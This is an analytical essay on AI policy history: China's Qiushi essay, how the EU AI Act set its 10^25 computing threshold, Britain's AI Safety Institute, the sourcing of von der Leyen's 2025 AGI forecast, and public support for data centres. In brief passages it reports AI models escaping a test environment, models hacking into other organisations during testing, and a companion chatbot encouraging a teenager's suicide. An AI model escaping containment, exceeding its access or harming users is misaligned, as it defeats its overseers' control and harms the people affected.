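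American politicians cite China as the reason not to slow down AI development, but China's official press has also warned that AI could be catastrophic. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

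The party chooses what to print in *Qiushi* deliberately, so the essay is good evidence of what it is willing to have said in public. It is weaker evidence of what Xi and his colleagues believe. China is behind in the most advanced models, so it has an interest in international rules that would restrain the leading country, which in turn has an interest in refusing them. Events by then, including the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July, would also alarm a careful official who had never read a forecast. A decision that required China to give something up, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, would be stronger evidence of what China's leaders believe than an essay.

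## Rules and institutions for future AI: the EU computing threshold and Britain's safety institute

Britain and the European Union both acted on general-purpose AI in late 2023, while warnings of catastrophe were in the news. On 2 November Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test new models. On 8 December EU negotiators agreed to place extra duties on any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Officials in both places had started work on general-purpose AI before the best-known warnings appeared, which raises the question of what the warnings added.

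### A law about documented harms

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Boine argues that its drafters had a series of scandals in mind. Amazon had built a tool for screening job applicants that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The Dutch tax authority's fraud software wrongly flagged thousands of families, most of them with dual nationality, and the authority stopped their childcare allowances and demanded repayment.

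The proposal fits this history well. It regulated uses of AI, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting strict rules for others, such as hiring, credit and policing. The Commission expected the strict rules to cover 5% to 15% of AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an early legal study of the negotiations. A company that supplied a model for others to build on only had to cooperate with the companies building on it. Scandals were one motive for the proposal. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, gives another in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*: "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law."

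### How general-purpose models entered the law

In Boine's account, the final negotiations between Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, were already under way when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Policymakers had little time or evidence, so they consulted the people who had followed OpenAI most closely, researchers who feared AGI.

The dates in Kutterer's study do not fit the start of this account. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the law. The French presidency gave it its own title in 2022. A Council text dated 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release, extended some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, and governments adopted it on 6 December. The three-way talks could not start until Parliament settled its own position on 14 June 2023.

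The Council's rules were weak because a company could escape them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Parliament went much further and wanted the makers of foundation models, the term then used for large general models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, with independent experts involved. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by then, and it was clear without any forecast that a product on that scale did not fit a law that regulated AI by its use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also says ChatGPT and similar models led lawmakers to add a separate set of rules.

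However, warnings about the future did reach the European Parliament. In April 2023 twelve of its members, including the two leading the work on the AI Act, replied publicly to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, promised rules for foundation models and asked for an international summit. Their reply is unusually good evidence that a warning got lawmakers' attention and led them to respond publicly, but weaker evidence that the warning changed the Act's text, since ChatGPT had already given them a reason to write such rules.

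In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked negotiators to close the terms-of-service loophole and create an AI Office. The final law does both, but Parliament had voted for an AI Office a month earlier, so the lobbying document can easily mislead readers about the institute's influence.

### The reasoning behind 10<sup>25</sup>

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to count the operations used in training. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable parameter for each word-piece of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 17 trillion word-pieces. The second uses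 the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Ten thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would perform that many operations in about a month.

The argument for a legal threshold based on training computing is that more computing makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The first claim rests on the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in January 2020. They found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as computing grows, in proportion to about C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear at a given error, but models trained with more computing have generally turned out to be more capable. Boine points out that some researchers doubted that scaling alone would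 lead to AGI. The argument for the threshold holds even if they are right, as long as the largest models of the day are among the most capable.

The second step is weaker. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google lobbied against the threshold by describing two models trained with the same number of operations. One had carefully checked data and constant safety testing and the other did not, so their risks differed. Supporters of a threshold conceded part of this. In *RCG Position Paper*, written for a group that works on global catastrophic risks, Bas (2023) noted that some small, specialised systems, such as models for drug discovery, are also dangerous.

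### Who proposed the line and who resisted it

Kutterer traces the idea of regulating by computing to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and reports that the idea entered the legislative debate late. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested, as "one simple approach", treating any foundation model that used more than a certain amount of computing, for example 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as potentially dangerous. In September, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the think tank The Future Society, proposed three tiers of rules. It counted about ten companies in the top tier and more than 400 in the bottom one. It proposed sorting models by how general their abilities were, using computing as an approximation "until better metrics are available".

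Parliament's June text had contained a precursor to the threshold, an instruction to the AI Office to publish guidelines on what counts as a "large training run". Boine overstates Parliament's role in saying that it adopted the computing argument, because the threshold itself came out of the three-way talks, where negotiators discussed figures from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>.

| Operations used in training | Who used or proposed the figure |
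|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Commission guidelines of 2025, as a sign that a model is general-purpose |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Bas, October 2023, who counted seven models above it |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | The AI Act, for models that it presumes to pose "systemic risk" |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | The paper of July 2023, and a US executive order that October |

The strongest resistance came from companies and from three governments. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) accepted a category for foundation models but asked negotiators to drop the mandatory use of independent experts. Google wanted performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but admitted that such tests were not yet established. Five months earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. He may well have been sincere, but his signature did not commit his employer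 to supporting a rule based on the same concern.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. This was a real disagreement about where risk comes from, but governments led by France also worried that heavy rules would hold back the European model builders Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as CEPA explains. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that tracked the talks, found them stalled on 1 December, with Mistral complaining loudly about the cost of compliance. That cost was probably small for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance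 Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, though it used the estimate to argue for stricter rules from 10<sup>24</sup>.

The final session opened at 3pm on 6 December, and negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models within 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. They kept the rules binding and set the computing threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure and the European models below it. No public document says that negotiators chose the number to spare Mistral. However, a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would have covered more companies and been harder for the French and German governments to accept.

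### What crossing the line means

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, have testers attack it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

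A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as test performance or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Negotiators thus treated computing as a quick first filter, which partly answers Google's objection.

### An expectation of AGI, or a convenient measure?

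The negotiating draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), does not mention AGI. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed "the most advanced general purpose AI models", with no reference to human ability. But its list of systemic risks clearly draws on the story of AI catastrophe. It includes control problems "relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The list also includes discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, so a negotiator who thought AGI absurd could have voted for the text out of concern about elections or bias.

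Some of the negotiators later said that these were their concerns. In March 2025 several people who had worked on the law objected that the Commission was weakening the code of practice that spells out the duties. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, cites the law's passage on bias, disinformation and democratic values. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* lists Carme Artigas, who led the talks for the Council, among the signatories and quotes their fear of election manipulation and foreign interference. The signatories were defending these parts of the text, so they had a reason to stress them. Even so, the letter is hard to reconcile with the view that the negotiators mainly had AGI in mind.

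The practical explanation has good support. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that computing is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, partly because regulators can quantify it. Erben and colleagues add that companies can estimate it before training begins, that outsiders can check it, and that it tracks cost, so a threshold based on it exempts small firms. These defences are not independent of the original proposal. Lennart Heim, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an author of both studies. He and Jaime Sevilla, another author of the Commission's study, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on computing trends that Kutterer cites for the origin of the idea.

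Negotiators also considered a tier for systems used "at scale", which they could have defined by the number of users instead of by computing. The Digital Services Act already put heavier duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, and Kutterer sees it as the model for the AI Act's tiers. Google objected that nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release. A computing threshold is better than a user threshold only if the aim is to identify a model before anyone uses it, and the main reason to want that is a belief that the next model may have dangerous new abilities. Officials could believe this without expecting AGI, but they had to accept some of what the people warning about AGI had told them. Kutterer considers that the debate over existential risk, together with the deadline and the example of the Digital Services Act, "likely played a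 role".

Without the warnings, Europe would probably still have regulated general-purpose models, because the Council had begun to do so before ChatGPT was released, and ChatGPT's hundred million users then made the gap in the rules obvious. It might well have classified the models by reach. The warnings most plausibly explain the computing threshold and the mention of self-replication and control. To confirm this, a historian would need the notes of the closed talks and the Commission's proposal, which had not been published when Kutterer wrote.

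### The chatbots in between

Boine's main criticism is that the law combines two conceptions of AI, one as software that makes decisions about people and may discriminate against them, and the other as a general ability that grows with computing power until it becomes dangerous. She calls these conceptions "incompatible" in her introduction but "not necessarily incompatible" later. The later wording is better, because a single law can regulate both hiring software and very large models, just as one can regulate both car brakes and fuel tanks.

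Her example of what falls between them is more convincing. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI offer users an invented friend or lover. One 14-year-old killed himself after a chatbot he had become romantically attached to encouraged him to do so. Such services use fairly small models, far below 10<sup>25</sup> operations and perhaps below the 10<sup>23</sup> that marks a general-purpose model. Companionship is also not on the list of high-risk uses. The danger comes from how the product simulates intimacy and encourages attachment, and neither the number of operations nor the list of uses accounts for that.

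Kutterer noticed the underlying problem in January 2024, before the final text was public. The law limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, so a harm that smaller models also cause may be overlooked, however widespread it is. But the gap is narrower than Boine implies. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. A regulator could use the ban against a companion service, although proving manipulation after a death protects people less well than imposing safety duties beforehand. Boine also cannot show that attention to large models caused the omission. Companion chatbots were a small business in 2021, and drafters working from past scandals would have missed them anyway.

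### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until a year later. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional staff for its AI Office, who can interview employees during investigations. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. It can shut a company out of the European market or fine it, and fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

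By then officials no longer had to rely on forecasts. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI's disclosure about its own models. The Commission listed "loss of control" as one of the systemic risks. When negotiators wrote about unintended problems of control in 2023, they were mostly making a prediction, which has held up better than the computing threshold they chose.

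The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has become outdated in two ways. First, hardware has become cheaper and companies have spent more, so more models pass the threshold each year. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Second, better training methods get more ability out of each operation, and newer models also gain ability by doing more computing when they answer a question. A dangerous model could therefore stay under the threshold while the AI Office is busy with harmless ones above it.

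The older half of the law has fared worse. On 7 May 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to slim down parts of the Act, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The rules for high-risk uses, including biometrics and law enforcement, came from documented scandals. They would start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, VOV World reported. Business had lobbied for relief, and the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, so the delay does not show that talk of future AI pushed these rules aside. That question belongs to a broader dispute with its own evidence.

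### Britain's taskforce and the letters of 2023

Britain began with a plan to build AI. On 13 March 2023, nine days before the Future of Life Institute published its letter, the government announced a taskforce to give the country its own capability in foundation models. In a policy paper on 29 March, it ruled out a new AI law or regulator for the time being. On 24 April it promised £100 million for the taskforce's work and spoke of both safety and wide adoption.

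The taskforce's purpose changed over the next three months. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three company heads signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected researchers. Sunak said the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

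The choice of chairman suggests more about the government's priorities than the speeches do. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written in the *Financial Times* in April that the world must slow down "the race to God-like AI". In September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Bengio joined its advisory board, and the staff concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. Within about three months, ministers had redirected an existing body and its budget towards the danger described in the letters.

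In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI altogether, but that people should not lose sleep over it. He also announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the institute, which has since reported a budget of £66 million a year.

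Some of this would have happened without any letter. The taskforce and its first £100 million came before the statement on extinction, and GPT-4, released on 14 March, would have impressed ministers on its own. Sunak also had other reasons to hold a summit, since he wanted to show that Britain still mattered after leaving the EU, and DeepMind is based in London. But it is difficult to explain a summit about catastrophic risk, and a government laboratory to look for it, without the warnings of catastrophe. The warnings' influence was limited, most clearly because Sunak proposed no law. He argued that the government should not rush to regulate what it did not yet understand, so companies gave up very little.

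### From safety to security

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. A month later it shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute. On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, mocked worries about safety. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would deal with serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government had still not introduced the binding rules it had promised.

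TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a definite shift, and noted that the government had formed a partnership with Anthropic at the same time. But the institute's work changed less than its name. It still tests leading systems before their release and describes its aim as understanding "advanced AI risks", with more than £15 million for outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* covered one such programme, worth £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. The responsible minister justified it by economic growth and by AI with safety "baked in from the start". Kyle dropped the topic of bias, a documented harm, but the study of weapons and loss of control continued under the word "security", which ministers and Washington found easier to accept.

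### A number and a staff

Political interest in extinction faded in both places after 2023, but both decisions have lasted, in different ways. The EU threshold stays in force until someone changes it, even if ministers turn to other subjects. The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> was part of an executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. A threshold written into law still has to be revised as training methods change, and the officials who would revise it face political difficulties of their own. During the 2026 revision of the Act, member states tried to limit the AI Office's powers, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

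The British institute can change its tests whenever models change. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. It also keeps people in government who would otherwise work elsewhere. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at OpenAI. Such staff can keep working on the same concerns even when the government or the institute's name changes. However, a minister can redirect the institute in a single speech, as Kyle did, and it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The AI Office could investigate and fine a company that refused.

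## The European Commission president's 2025 forecast and its sources

The European Commission drafts the EU's long-term budget, and its AI Office enforces the EU's rules for large models. On 20 May 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." A civil liberties group asked the Commission for the source of this forecast and eventually got an answer, which is rare for a politician's remark about AI.

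### The forecast's place in the speech

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen argued that the next budget, for 2028 to 2034, must be less rigid. Negotiators had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance, in 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was flexible. Since then the EU had faced a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an energy crisis. She gave AI as an example of a change nobody had planned for, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. She also promised a European Competitiveness Fund that would invest in AI, space, biotechnology, clean technology and defence.

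The president could have supported her conclusion without giving a date, because she said straight after the forecast that nobody could yet tell how far technology would have advanced by the end of the next budget. The Commission had also proposed a more flexible budget and a competitiveness fund in February 2025, three months before the speech, so neither idea can have come from the forecast.

### The request and the reply

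EU law gives citizens and residents the right to see documents held by EU institutions. Under Regulation 1049/2001, an institution has 15 working days to answer a request and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. A Commission department took the extra time to answer *AI Act presentation* (2025), a request on the website AskTheEU, because it had to consult colleagues elsewhere. It then released the slides.

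The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, used this right to ask what data the forecast was based on. It waited about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). A first answer should take at most six weeks, though a refusal followed by an appeal can double that.

The Commission replied that it had relied on its departments' professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. L'Indipendente names these four people but does not say which of their statements the Commission used.

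Their best-known public remarks from before the speech do not agree on a date. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Huang had said a year earlier that AI might pass any human test within five years. Bengio wrote in 2023 that superhuman AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. Only Amodei's remark contains the year that von der Leyen gave, and he offered it as the earliest possibility, so if it was the source, someone in the Commission changed "could" to "expect".

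The reply also contained at least one link that came from ChatGPT. ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission had not disclosed its use of the chatbot. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson responded that staff use AI in their daily work and that "there is always human oversight".

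The link does not show when an official used ChatGPT. If the official used it while preparing the speech in May, the reply records the hasty research done for the speech. But the official may have asked ChatGPT for supporting sources only after ICCL's request arrived. In that case, the reply is a justification that staff put together afterwards, and the four people it cites may have had nothing to do with the speech.

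| Link in the chain | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Altman, Huang and Bengio speak publicly about AI's progress | Their essays, posts and interviews | Which remarks the Commission used |
| Commission staff read the remarks | The reply to ICCL | Who read them, and whether this was before 20 May |
| Someone turns them into an expectation for 2026 | None in press accounts of the reply | Who chose the date, and whether anyone checked it |
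| Von der Leyen gives the speech | The Commission's text and news reports that quote the same words | Whether she believed the forecast |

### Tracing a claim through official records

The third link is the most important, and a differently worded request might have documented it. The regulation covers documents that already exist, so officials may respond to a question about the basis of a claim by writing a new answer. A researcher would do better to request every dated draft of the speech, each department's comments and the briefing notes. The first draft containing the forecast would show when it was added, and the comments might show who suggested it and whether anyone objected. Historians used DARPA's drafts from 1982 and 1983 to trace the Japanese threat in the same way.

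The Commission can refuse such a request to protect its internal deliberations or a company's commercial interests, and it has used the second exception broadly. The Irish Times (2026) reported that a senior official, Roberto Viola, tried to withhold letters written by technology companies on the grounds that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests". One was a courteous letter on behalf of Amazon's chief executive that expressed hope of contributing to European competitiveness. Delay is another obstacle. According to the European Ombudsman, a network of journalists wrote to the Commission in April 2025 about systemic delays in handling requests.

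Some claims are distinctive enough to trace without a request. In a September 2025 speech, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business matched the figure to a well-known paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The university had investigated the paper, which was retracted four months before the speech. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that this was the source. Von der Leyen's "next year" is too common a phrase to trace this way.

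### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her statement. It had 73 signatories from Europe and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later Shrishak and Birhane counted more than 200 (*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). Kris Shrishak is the ICCL fellow the Commission had sent its reply to. The signatories work in fields including computer science, cognitive science, psychology and sociology (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*).

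The letter's signatories call the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate". *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces a passage in which they dismiss the remarks of Amodei, Huang and Altman as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They add that repeating such remarks damages Europe's credibility and feeds a speculative bubble. They also worry about the Commission's staff, who regulate and buy from AI companies and need to be able to judge their claims. Besides asking von der Leyen for a retraction, they ask her to examine companies' marketing claims carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

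The passage on the Commission's sources leaves out Bengio, who does not run an AI company and has warned about AI for years. The charge that the Commission relied on people selling AI is still mostly right, but including him makes the evidence less one-sided than the letter suggests.

A Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should allow for different scenarios. This is a fair description of the speech's argument, but von der Leyen had plainly said "we expect". The answer depends heavily on the word "approach", since a machine can approach human reasoning without matching it.

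Others blurred that distinction too. MLex summarised the forecast as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the speech.

### The sourcing, judged by what was known in May 2025

The Commission's sourcing was poor. Three of the four people it cited run companies that benefit when governments expect rapid progress. They could still be right, and officials had good reason to listen to Amodei and Altman, who had seen models that outsiders had not. But officials also had to allow for the executives' commercial interest and look for other opinions. Apart from citing Bengio, the reply gives little sign that they did.

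A better source, the *International AI Safety Report*, was easy to find. A large international group of experts led by Bengio had published it in January 2025, with an advisory panel that included an EU representative. The report described disagreement among experts about whether progress in the coming years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Surveys of AI researchers also gave later dates on average, though for machines that outperform people at every task, which is much harder than approaching human reasoning. Von der Leyen could have said that some leading developers expected AI to approach human reasoning as early as 2026 and that other experts disagreed. That would have supported her case for a flexible budget at least as well, because expert disagreement is a reason for flexibility.

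In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2026) offers a broader explanation for weak sourcing of this kind. She argues that large technology companies now produce so much of the research on AI that regulators depend on them for knowledge, which she calls "epistemic capture". Her essay does not discuss the speech, which fits her account only partly. The executives' views were available to any newspaper reader, and the Commission could have used an independent source that it had helped to set up.

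The signatories also overstated their case. According to CADE, they held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But in the months before the speech, companies had begun to train models to work through problems step by step, and scores in mathematics and programming had risen sharply. In July 2025, four months before the letter, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These results were relevant evidence, though they did not prove that human-level reasoning was near.

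### The forecast, judged by the results of 2026

The forecast has held up well. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games, AI has approached human reasoning in any ordinary sense of the phrase, and it has overtaken almost everyone in advanced mathematics.

People with no product to sell agree that there has been a large change. In June 2026, Leiden University (2026) quoted the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, a former Dutch science minister, on a "major transformation" of research. He said that "automated proof generation and machine-generated reasoning" had affected mathematics more deeply than most disciplines. Dijkgraaf was supporting a declaration, with more than 2,300 signatories, that asks mathematicians to agree on standards for using AI, rather than promoting the technology.

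Whether AI has matched people at mental work in general is a different question, and the answer still depends on the definition. Astra's much lower score on AutomationBench is a reason for caution. Some researchers also still object to the industry's language. Altman announced that "we are now in the singularity", meaning a point at which machine intelligence transforms everything. Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence replied in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* (Dengel), where he calls this picture deceptive and warns against hype. One can agree with him and still accept that von der Leyen's more modest forecast came true.

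The letter was therefore right to call the forecast unscientific, but the forecast was not inaccurate, as the letter claimed. Its accuracy does not justify the sourcing, because the same method could easily have produced a bad forecast. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025. An official who used his remark instead of Amodei's would have told the conference to expect this. Nothing in the Commission's reply suggests that its staff had a way to tell which executive to trust.

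Officials can now compare the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 with what followed. Amodei's early date looks much better than the signatories' confidence that nothing of the kind was near. He has as strong a stake in the answer as before, but his record is a reason to take his next forecast more seriously.

### Looking for an effect on the budget

ICCL's request shows where the Commission said a sentence came from, but not that the sentence changed any budget line. On 16 July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she described it as "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". That matches what she had asked for in May, but also the Commission's plans of February. Euronews (2025) reported budget pressures unrelated to AI. Von der Leyen wanted money for Ukraine that no single government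 could veto, and the Commission had to start repaying its pandemic debt at an estimated €24 billion a year.

Shrishak and Birhane had good reason to look for official documents that repeat the forecast, but they cite no budget document that does. Their main example is the Commission's *AI Continent* plan, which describes the next frontier models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission published this plan in April 2025, about six weeks before the speech, so the speech cannot have introduced AGI into its AI policy. The Commission's October strategy for spreading the use of AI, *Stratégie pour l'application de l'IA* (2025), opens with the "unprecedented" pace of progress, but that passage gives no date for human reasoning in AI.

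Shrishak and Birhane also list what they regard as the costs of speculation: the Commission's in-house chatbot, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and the nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. But the cloud payments came before the speech and mostly before the generative AI boom, and an office may buy a chatbot simply because its staff find it useful.

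Von der Leyen's later statements went much further than the one in May 2025. In September 2026 she called for "pacing" the most advanced models because of their disruptive potential, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). On 13 November, after a summit in Dublin, she said the EU needed €500 billion for computing power and leading models of its own. The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

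These statements are poor evidence for the influence of the 2025 forecast, because by then the models themselves gave her a reason to act. People can also want the money without expecting AGI soon. Six days after the Dublin summit, IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reported that European founders and scientists had asked the Commission for a dedicated AI budget. They included Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. To attribute any of the €500 billion to the 2025 forecast, a researcher would need dated budget papers showing that officials changed a figure because of it.

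## Public money and local land for data centres

Most of the money that expectations about AI attract goes into data centres, buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for customers. Companies pay for nearly all of these buildings, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. It cites forecasts that AI-related investment in 2026 will come close to $600 billion in the United States and exceed $1 trillion worldwide. One investment manager estimates additional spending from 2026 to 2030 at $7.5 trillion, roughly the combined GDP of Japan and France in 2025.

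### Forms of public help

Governments contribute far less money than companies, and much of their help does not appear in budgets as AI spending. Direct investment is the most visible kind. The US Commerce Department took an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, using money it had already awarded the company as grants, and Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI start-ups in 2026. The federal loans in the congressional briefing went to mining companies such as Lithium Americas, so they have little to do with data centres.

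Texas exempts equipment for big data centres from sales tax, and the cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites this figure from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies. Texas created the exemption in 2013, so recent forecasts of AGI did not persuade legislators to adopt it. The AI boom has since made the exemption much more expensive, and this required no new vote.

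Governments also supply land and power. A week before he left office in January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for data centres of a gigawatt or more, as Just Security noted. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In much of the eastern United States, the grid operator forecasts demand for a future year and holds an auction to pay power plants to be available then. Planned data centres add to that forecast, so they can raise household bills before they open. Residents at a Delaware town hall raised this worry about a proposed data centre, according to WHYY's *New Castle County residents fight back against proposed data center*.

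### Stargate

Stargate is a company that OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (21 January 2025), the founders said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs and a "strategic capability" for national security. They mentioned AGI only near the end, where they said they looked forward to developing AI, "in particular AGI", and that the project was critical to doing so.

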